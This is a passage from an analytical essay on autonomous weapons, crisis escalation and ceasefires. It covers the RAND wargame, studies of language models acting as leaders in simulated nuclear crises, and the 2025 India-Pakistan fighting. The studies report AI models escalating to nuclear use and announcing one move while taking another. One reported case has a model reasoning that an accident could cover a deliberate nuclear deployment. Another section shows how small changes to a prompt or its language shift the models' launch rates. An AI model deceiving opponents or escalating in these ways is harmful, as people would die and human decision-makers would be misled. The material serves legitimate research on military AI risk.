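In the American and Japanese forces, people made most of the decisions and machines did much of the fighting. China left many decisions to machines but had more people in the line of fire, partly because it had been slow to modernise. RAND judged the Chinese arrangement more dangerous, because a machine may make an unexpected move, and if the enemy's response kills people, the pressure to retaliate is strong. The drawback of the allied arrangement was that it left China to decide when the conflict would intensify.

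This comparison is suggestive at best. The sides differed in both who made the decisions and who was exposed to attack, and a single game cannot separate the two effects. China also started the crisis, and a side trying to change the status quo may escalate more regardless of its equipment.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The brigade in Berlin deterred attack because an attacker would have had to kill its soldiers, whereas an attacker can destroy a drone without killing anyone. However, replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. That signal is hard to send because a ship looks much the same from outside whether or not its missile defences are on automatic. China did not respond to the exercise, but it may have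 missed the change, or noticed it and been unimpressed.

The report's most important conclusion for ceasefires is that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, explained how this might happen. Suppose one side slows its attacks to show that it is ready to talk. A weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as an opening and attack harder. The first side would then have good reason to think the enemy had rejected its offer, although nobody in the enemy's government had seen it. Laird's example is hypothetical, and the summary of the game contains no such episode.

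Laird also worried about inadvertent nuclear escalation. In his example, set around 2030, NATO drives back an invasion by using swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Russia's Baltic territory of Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of defences and command networks. Moscow might therefore mistake a conventional campaign for an attempt to disarm it, and consider using its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

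The game has considerable limits, above all that it was a single game. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation pointed out that the result of any wargame depends on who plays. The human players had to imagine how weapons that did not yet exist would behave. If they expected autonomous systems to be erratic or aggressive, the game may have reflected those expectations. It can show that a certain path to war is conceivable, but another group might have stopped at the failed blockade.

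Later studies have addressed some of these problems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023, designed as a randomised trial that varied how much experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop exercise about the South China Sea in which both powers had large uncrewed fleets. According to the article, remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works, so human decisions are not always well informed. League and Dawson (2026) acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know* that the cause of escalation by AI players is still unsettled.

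### Fighting faster than people can intervene

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its game, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The published summary gives clearer evidence that misunderstanding caused the escalation than that speed did. The Americans had time to wonder what the blockade was for, and people rather than machines decided to sink the submarine.

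The argument about speed does not depend on the game, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* sets it out. If two opposing systems each aim to win the immediate engagement, firing first may be the better choice for each, whatever the other does, even though both sides would be better off if neither fired. Each system's move then changes the other's best move, and they may go through many rounds before an officer has understood the first. Human approval may not help much, since automation bias is likely to be strong when a commander has only minutes to answer a warning that Russian tanks are crossing the border.

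The flash crash that Scharre and others use as an analogy happened on 6 May 2010. After a large sale of futures contracts, trading programs sold rapidly to one another, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones index of American shares was down by about 9%. The Center's article describes high-frequency trading programs as the primary drivers but says the definitive cause remains unclear. It also says that human investors made the fall worse by selling. The crash is good evidence that programs following sensible rules can together produce a result that nobody wanted, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen in war.

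Weapons also differ from shares. A program can sell a million shares in an instant, but a drone flying at 150 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 50 km, and somebody could recall it in that time if the link still worked. Armies also run out of missiles. However, share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, while the deaths of soldiers and the sinking of ships cannot be undone. The danger is greatest where weapons are already close together or where the attack is itself software, as in cyberwarfare.

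Many of the physical systems that have to act at machine speed are defensive. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites missile defences on warships and devices that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank. These systems can mistake an airliner for a missile, but they are built to stop incoming weapons rather than to attack the enemy's territory. Loitering munitions often work slowly enough for a person to approve each strike. An army could therefore automate its defences and keep human approval for attacks, although its attacks would be somewhat slower and would need a radio link that the enemy could jam.

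People who support autonomous weapons take the danger seriously too. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) opposed a global ban on them but warned that their unchecked use could lead to unintended escalation. CNAS, a Washington research institute, noted in 2021 that ending a war could become much harder if combat outpaced human control. Leaders might agree on terms while their systems were still responding to one another's last attacks.

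### Slowing the machines down

After the 2010 crash, American markets introduced "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which temporarily halt trading when a price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, software on both sides would pause or reduce offensive operations. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

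The article itself says the main weakness is that no authority can halt everyone on a battlefield at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading. An attacker could also move just slowly enough to avoid triggering the pause, or seize what it wanted and then benefit from the halt. Checking that the enemy had installed the circuit breaker would be as hard as checking any other software in a weapon. A state could install one in its own weapons without a treaty, but it would then be the only side to pause.

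Governments may also choose not to use the fastest systems. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects that senior American officials would limit fully autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because they would worry about escalation and could not see how the AI reached its decisions. This is plausible early in a crisis, when leaders have time and want to avoid a war, but less plausible once their forces are losing.

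AI might also prevent mistakes by giving leaders better information. War on the Rocks points to uncrewed aircraft and submarines that could keep watch for longer than crewed ones, and suggests that AI could help leaders manage escalation. If an uncrewed aircraft showed that a supposed invasion force was still in its barracks, a government could ignore a false warning. But a state that could find every enemy missile might be tempted to destroy them all. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may be better at deception than at seeing through it, which would keep nuclear forces hidden and deterrence intact.

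### When the loss is only a machine

Uncrewed weapons may also calm a crisis because losing one kills nobody. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have found restraint much harder to defend at home.

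But an enemy that expects such restraint has less reason to hold its fire. CIMSEC's *U.S.-China Tensions and How the Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk* (2019), written soon after the incidents near Hormuz, argued that autonomous craft make tempting targets and so increase the risk of miscalculation. RAND's game followed this pattern. China may have thought it could safely sink an uncrewed ship and shoot down uncrewed aircraft, but the allies lost patience and responded by killing a submarine crew. Wong's team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

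## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The players in RAND's wargame had to imagine how military AI would behave. Since 2024, researchers have had large language models make the decisions themselves. These models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, generate text after training on vast amounts of human writing. They play the leaders or advisers of states in a crisis, pick actions from a menu and write out their reasons. Most of this research measures how far the models escalate. For the end of a war, it matters more whether and why they stop, concede or settle.

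The research began with a 2024 study led by Juan-Pablo Rivera. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Each day for 14 simulated days, eight invented nations, all run by copies of one model, chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, all since replaced by newer models. Every model escalated at first, and none brought tensions back down over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly.

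However, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Both findings can be true because the study scored a step such as opening peace talks at −2 and a nuclear attack at 60, so a single attack outweighed 29 such steps.

### Payne's tournament

Two years later, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their makers have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads,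 and the other had a much larger army.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action). Both sides moved at the same time. The models could choose from 30 actions: eight concessions, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and 21 escalating steps ranging from diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

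No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, including the option to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. The models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in 6.9% of their choices.

The finding of "no concessions" depends partly on Payne's scale, which treats a return to pre-crisis positions as the status quo and scores it zero. For an army that has taken ground, pulling back to its starting line is a large concession, and many real ceasefire talks fail over it. The models were therefore slightly more accommodating than the finding suggests.

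In 95% of games, at least one side also reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in the disputed area. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures probably overstate how often the models chose to use a nuclear weapon. They count every action with a value of 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. They also appear to include accidents. The simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher.

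All-out nuclear war, the highest level on the scale, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and the accident rule raised it to all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes describe this as GPT-5.2's choice. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games and never went further.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the rate was 18% according to the main text, but 4 out of 28 (14%) according to the appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" succeeded at about the same rate as nuclear-level actions overall, in 77 of 285 attempts (27%).

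### What the signals were worth

A ceasefire depends on each side believing what the other says it will do, so it matters how often the models did what they had announced. GPT-5.2 roughly did so 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. At low levels of force, Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents did not adjust, even though each turn's prompt showed them the record of the last five turns.

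Payne's measure of honesty is rough. It counted a signal as honest if the action fell within 50 points of it, but the steps on the scale are unevenly spaced. Steps near the bottom are close together, so a model could announce sanctions (30) and order a ground advance under sustained bombardment (70) without counting as deceptive. Near the top, steps are 50 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal could count as deceptive. This may partly explain Claude's reliability at low levels.

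The signals were also of little use as offers. Both sides moved at once, so each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, alongside the action the other had already taken. A leader could not propose a truce and wait for the reply before deciding whether to attack.

Accidents created a small version of the attribution problem, because only the side that had suffered one knew it was an accident. At least one happened in 86% of games. That side could admit the accident in a public statement, but in some games the model's reasoning included a plan to exploit the confusion. Claude's reasoning, for example, was that an accidental escalation might give cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, because the opponent would see both as parts of one plan. A government whose drone strays after a ceasefire could be tempted to exploit the confusion in the same way if it would rather have the enemy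 fear it than trust it.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline in the story and could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2's play differed most between the two settings. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its most escalatory action in a game was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (a median of 175 on the escalation scale). With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, the median rose to 900, and it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, largely because it failed to predict the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

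In one game, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would get all of the disputed mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind at turn 15. It wrote that it had no later turn in which to recover and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The reasoning is sound within the game, because the game stops after turn 15 and the enemy cannot retaliate after that. A real government that used a nuclear weapon an hour before a deadline would still face the consequences after the deadline passed. Some of the last-minute escalation therefore reflects the game's abrupt end rather than the time pressure that real leaders experience.

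The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories than those without. In one, according to the briefing, the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and survival required decisive nuclear action first. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the briefing mentioned the nuclear taboo only to add that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. However, he mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier runs of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

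If it did, the result matters for ceasefires, because a ceasefire has a starting time. Where the terms freeze the front line, each side keeps the ground it holds at that hour. An adviser that becomes more aggressive as a deadline approaches would be most dangerous in the last hours before the ceasefire begins.

### Why conceding could not pay

No model made a concession. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of his game are a simpler explanation.

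On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than the other. If one side proposed a ceasefire while the other kept bombarding, the side that proposed it lost territory. If both proposed a ceasefire, neither gained territory and the game went on, because the rules did not let them end it by agreeing on terms. The game could end only when one side had gained enough territory, one surrendered, both launched all-out nuclear war at once, or time ran out.

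Payne's rules also removed the costs of war that create a bargaining range in Fearon's model. Fighting wore down both armies, but only territory decided the winner, and what one side gained the other lost. Without those costs, the range in the earlier example shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to the single point 0.6. In the contest over minerals, the rules also forbade dividing the prize. A rational player under such rules has almost nothing to gain by settling.

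The models were not shown the formula, but they were shown how territory changed after each turn and could infer which choices gained territory. The stories also discouraged backing down. In one, three allies were watching, and any sign of weakness would set off a wave of defections. A model that refuses to back down after being given this story may simply be treating its briefing as true.

But the rules did not force anyone to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the same scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One side slowly lost a little territory and accepted this. This was the closest the tournament came to a truce, and it held because both players were restrained. Against Claude and Gemini, the same restraint invited attack. Both had learned that GPT-5.2 would probably not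 retaliate, so no credible threat backed its assurance of restraint.

Claude also showed that a model can decline to act on its briefing. In the first-strike story, it noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the attack it was meant to prevent. Claude's first move was to return its forces to their starting positions, and it eventually won. In another game with the same story, Gemini launched all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.

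### When negotiating costs nothing

Payne (2025) published *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* six months before the tournament, and its results suggest almost the opposite. He gave a series of one-off decisions to five models, all now superseded: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In the crisis scenarios, the models could negotiate, match the opponent's move or escalate. Negotiating guaranteed a gain of 0.5 points of territory. Matching had a 50% chance of gaining 1 point and escalating a 25% chance of gaining 2, so all three options were worth 0.5 points on average.

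Across three crises written in English, the models escalated in one of 720 valid decisions. They negotiated in 407 and matched in 312. Payne concluded that earlier warnings about escalation, including Rivera's, were too simple, and suggested that the language of diplomacy leads a model to behave like a responsible statesman. When he translated one of the crises into French, the models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, or about 5%, compared with about 0.1% in English.

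Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. The studies' designs explain much of it. In the 2025 study, the peaceful option brought a guaranteed gain, no opponent could exploit it, and escalating offered no better return on average. In the tournament, a peaceful move lost ground whenever the other side made a harsher one. The 2025 study also offered only three options, so a model could appear firm without being reckless by picking the middle one, and most did when they weren't negotiating. The tournament offered 21 ways to escalate, and what counted as a middle option became more severe as both sides escalated.

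Payne's 2025 study also presented each crisis in two versions with identical odds, one in which the state stood to gain territory and one in which it was trying to limit a loss. In the border dispute, the models negotiated 68% of the time when they stood to gain but only 25% of the time when they were losing. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five models. In a maritime crisis, the figures were 55% and 24%, while in a milder dispute over trade routes the models nearly always negotiated. People also tend to gamble when they face a loss, a pattern described by prospect theory. A model may therefore advise the staff on the losing side of a war to fight on, when it would have recommended talks to the winner.

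The effect came from the wording of the choices. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical symbols, with no story, both models calculated that the options were equal and gave indifference as their answer every time.

### Real countries and fixed answers

In August 2026, a team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 151 short scenarios and varied which country faced the decision and how threatening the situation sounded, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Newer versions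 of at least the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and GPT models have since appeared, and Meta has moved on from Llama 4.

About half of the scenarios were crises with five possible answers: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%.

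In this benchmark, choosing not to escalate had no consequences, because each scenario ended with the model's answer and no enemy took advantage. This probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of the tournament. The benchmark also cannot show whether a model would stay restrained after the other side had exploited its restraint.

The share of nuclear options depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant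 difference for the other five.

The 25 scenarios on arms control come closest to testing whether a model will settle. They offered only two answers, to cooperate with an agreement or not, though real negotiators rarely give a plain yes or no. GLM refused 72% of the time and Gemini 69%. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Many of the original refusals were therefore probably conditional acceptances.

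### The same question in Japanese

In another experiment from August 2026, the model had no opponent to play against. For *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) wrote nine rounds of a fictional contest between Alpha and Beta over a resource and asked a model to make Alpha's move in the tenth and last. The moves ranged from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy Beta and win the game without retaliation. Touchent's prompt included the Alpha leaders' expectation that they would win, but nothing about civilians or morality.

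Touchent used three versions of the history, in which Alpha was losing badly, level, or so far ahead that it would win without launching. He tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 93% to 17%. When Alpha was losing, Japanese made little difference to Claude Sonnet, which still launched in 90% of runs, but the rate for the larger Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90% to 43%.

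Other languages did not reliably reduce launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro still launched every time in French and Portuguese, well above its rate in English. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash launched in most runs whatever the language. Several of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models, now have successors.

To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%. So most of the effect came from the language of the reasoning. In Japanese, the model often brought up moral cost and the loss of millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. Even in English, it launched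 in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasons and its decision together.

Without any instruction about how to think, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93%, a change nearly as large as the one from English to Japanese reasoning. Because an instruction unrelated to war can more than double the launch rate, no single figure from such a test can be treated as the model's true behavior.

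Touchent measured whether a model launched nuclear weapons, so an answer could count as restrained even if the model kept fighting. In the two Japanese answers he prints as examples of restraint, the model chose level 8, the heaviest conventional attack available.

He presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about using nuclear weapons. Payne had faced a similar problem in 2025 and left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often declined to make military decisions. Both choices are understandable, since a refusal gives little to analyse, but refusing is also a way of not escalating, and these designs kept it out of the results. The board game also makes launching look more acceptable, because there is nothing wrong with capturing every piece in a game.

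GPT-5.2 took part in the tournament, the benchmark and the language test. In the language test, it launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, where launching in the last round guaranteed a win. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of the benchmark's crises. In the tournament, it was restrained or aggressive depending on whether the story had a deadline. A researcher could therefore make the model look dangerous or safe by choosing the test design.

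### Turning escalation down

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, others should make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rebuilding Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model well behind the leading models even in 2025. They used only the version that starts without a conflict and ran each variant ten times.

They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by 8%. Asking the model to think privately about how to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28%, and asking it to think about ways to de-escalate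 reduced it by 57%.

Neither method stopped the invented nations from escalating. Their escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly, and ended at 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt, compared with 11.1 with neither. The de-escalation prompt reduced nuclear attacks to zero, but there were only about six across all ten runs without it, an average of 0.08 per nation per run.

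Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature, but they show only that one model can follow an instruction to be careful. They did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so it is unclear whether the advice improved or only became less aggressive. They argue that a model with little safety training is a hard test because it should be more inclined to escalate, but such a model may also be easier to steer. An officer who wanted support for an attack could also add 50 words telling the model to be less cautious.

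### A model on a real staff

None of these experiments tested how officers act on a model's advice. In practice, a language model would serve as a decision-support system, and a person could ignore it. Any harm would come before the final decision, when a model drafts the list of options or describes what the enemy probably intends, and staff accept its output because of automation bias.

A military staff would also use a different system from those tested, with its own instructions, access to intelligence reports and possibly additional training. Jensen and colleagues stress that anyone planning to use such a system should test it directly, since results for the underlying model may not carry over. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they cannot say whether officers would have threatened nuclear force more or less often. Evidence from other work is mixed at best for the models.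 In the earlier comparison with 107 national security experts, which left out nuclear options, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with details of the scenario.

The instability does seem to carry over. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five runs of the same crisis question produced the same answer only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once has no sign that the next answer might differ. Asking several times, and in several wordings, would reveal the problem with very little effort. Lowering the temperature would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

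The enemy would have a harder time predicting what the model would do. It could buy access to the same commercial model and test it, but it would not know the prompt, the documents or the language the model was reasoning in. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 threatened and held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted another bluff just before the nuclear strike that ended the game. A government that studied a rival's software in quiet times could make the same mistake in the last days before a ceasefire.

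These experiments barely test whether a model can recognise an acceptable offer, which a staff trying to end a war would want to know. A better test would let two models divide a territory, exchange proposals before either moves, and end the simulated war by agreement. It should also count each side's losses in the final score and continue for some time after the agreement, so that each side has a chance to break it.

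## India and Pakistan in May 2025: both sides claim victory

Unlike the language models in Payne's tournament, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, agreed to stop fighting. Their ceasefire came after four days of fighting in May 2025, and each government told its public that it had won. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting the worst direct military violence between the two since the Kargil War of 1999. It was also the first time both had used drones to damage each other.

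### Four days of fighting

The fullest chronology is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which the political scientist Christopher Clary pieced together within three weeks from official briefings, satellite images and debris. He calls it a rough draft because both countries' media had spread a lot of false information.

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. Five were in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and two were in Pakistani Punjab, near Indian-administered Kashmir. The other two, in the cities of Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper inside Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India avoided military targets and described the strikes as "non-escalatory". Within hours, Pakistan appears to have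 shot down several Indian jets over Indian territory.

According to India, Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles that night. India responded on the morning of 8 May with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions aimed at air defence radars, and said it had disabled a radar in Lahore. The two sides attacked each other with drones again the following night. India said it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so Pakistanis saw India's response as a second unprovoked attack, this time on their two largest cities.

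The heaviest fighting came on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan used larger one-way attack drones and short-range ballistic missiles. India struck at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, just over a mile from the headquarters for Pakistan's nuclear planning. A Swiss research centre concluded that India waited for Pakistan's attack to finish and then struck between 2 and 5 am, according to Hindustan Times' *India established air superiority over Pak, forced ceasefire*. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, described the opposite sequence, telling Reuters in an interview carried by BusinessWorld that the attack on Nur Khan left his country no option but to retaliate. Clary doubts that either side could have known whose turn it was to respond.

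By then the United States had decided to get involved. On 8 May, Vice President JD Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what officials described as alarming intelligence, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Overnight, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no such meeting had been scheduled.

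At 9:15 am Indian time, Pakistan's director general of military operations rang his Indian counterpart on their hotline and got no answer. The two spoke briefly at 1:15 pm. At about 3:30 pm they agreed to stop all firing from 5 pm. President Trump announced the ceasefire at 5:25 pm, about half an hour before India did.

Within hours of the ceasefire, people in Srinagar and Jammu reported explosions and drones overhead. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, accused Pakistan of repeated violations, which Pakistan denied, accusing India in turn. Neither government published evidence that would settle who had sent the drones, or whether anyone had ordered them to fly after 5 pm. Smugglers also fly drones across this border, and nervous gunners sometimes fire when no drone is there. The two governments had no neutral monitors and had published no detailed ceasefire text, but on 12 May the DGMOs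 used the hotline to reaffirm the ceasefire. The hotline was enough in this case because neither government wanted to use the reported drones as a reason to resume the war.

### How much the drones decided for themselves

The Harpy is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon in this conflict. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles until it detects a radar's signal and then dives on the source without further approval. It does not need AI to do this. The newer Harop can also home in on radars, but its camera and data link let an operator pick a target or call off an attack. India has not said how its crews used either weapon. Debris and official statements identify Turkish drones on the Pakistani side, such as the armed Songar and the one-way Yiha-III, but do not show that any of them chose its own targets.

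The claims about AI are even weaker. India's government described Akashteer, the army's air defence network, as fully automated, and Indian officers later credited AI software with helping them sort intelligence and find targets. Neither has released anything that would let outsiders check how much the software contributed or whether a person approved each engagement.

Two of India's military leaders during the conflict gave different accounts of whether Indian weapons hit the Kirana Hills, an area near the Pakistani city of Sargodha that has been linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Two days after the ceasefire, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who had directed India's air operations, told reporters that "We have not hit Kirana Hill." On 25 August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, said India had sent many loitering munitions to look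 for radars around Sargodha, about 10 km from the hills. He said such a weapon searches for about two hours, and if it finds no target "it comes down and hits somewhere". One of them, he said, "must have" hit the hills.

The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* presents the strike as fact, but Chauhan had inferred it, partly from pictures of smoke in the Pakistani media. Clary had found minimal evidence of any strike there, and at least one of the circulating videos came from another conflict. Chauhan also said that Bharti had rightly denied that India *targeted* the hills. Outlook India's *‘No Intent To Hit Nuke Site, Low-Fuel Indian Drone Struck Kirana Hills’* quotes both men and shows that Bharti had denied that India *hit* them.

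Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, doubted that the munition was a stray. He said the hills were hit "very, very accurately" and that Washington took an interest only after that, according to Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). The second claim is doubtful because American alarm began on 9 May, before the large air base strikes. It can be true only if the munition fell on one of the earlier nights, and Chauhan did not say when it fell.

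If Chauhan's guess is correct, a weapon with no target came down near a nuclear site during a war between nuclear powers, and the country that launched it still could not say so for certain 15 months later. Pakistan would have been even less able to tell an accident from a warning. The 1907 Hague rules required a torpedo that missed its target to become harmless, but the munition Chauhan describes ends its flight with a live warhead.

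A munition that can stay in the air for hours would also be awkward in a ceasefire. The two DGMOs gave their forces about an hour and a half to stop. Unless its operator could recall it, a munition that took off at 3:20 pm, just before their call, could have stayed in the air until 5:20 pm and attacked a radar after the ceasefire had begun. There is no sign that this happened. An army could easily avoid it by halting launches as soon as talks begin, or by agreeing on a start time late enough for its longest-flying munition to come down first.

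### What the governments admitted later

By mid-May, Pakistan was claiming to have shot down six Indian jets on the first day of the fighting. India neither confirmed nor denied losses until 31 May, when Chauhan said in Singapore that it had lost fighters on 7 May through tactical mistakes, which it had then corrected. His government has still not given a number. Clary found supporting evidence for up to four losses, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* also counts four: a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi 30. Pakistan's claim, already higher than both counts, had grown to seven jets and a Heron drone by the first anniversary, according to Gokce's *Pakistan, India mark 1 year of May cross-border conflict* (2026).

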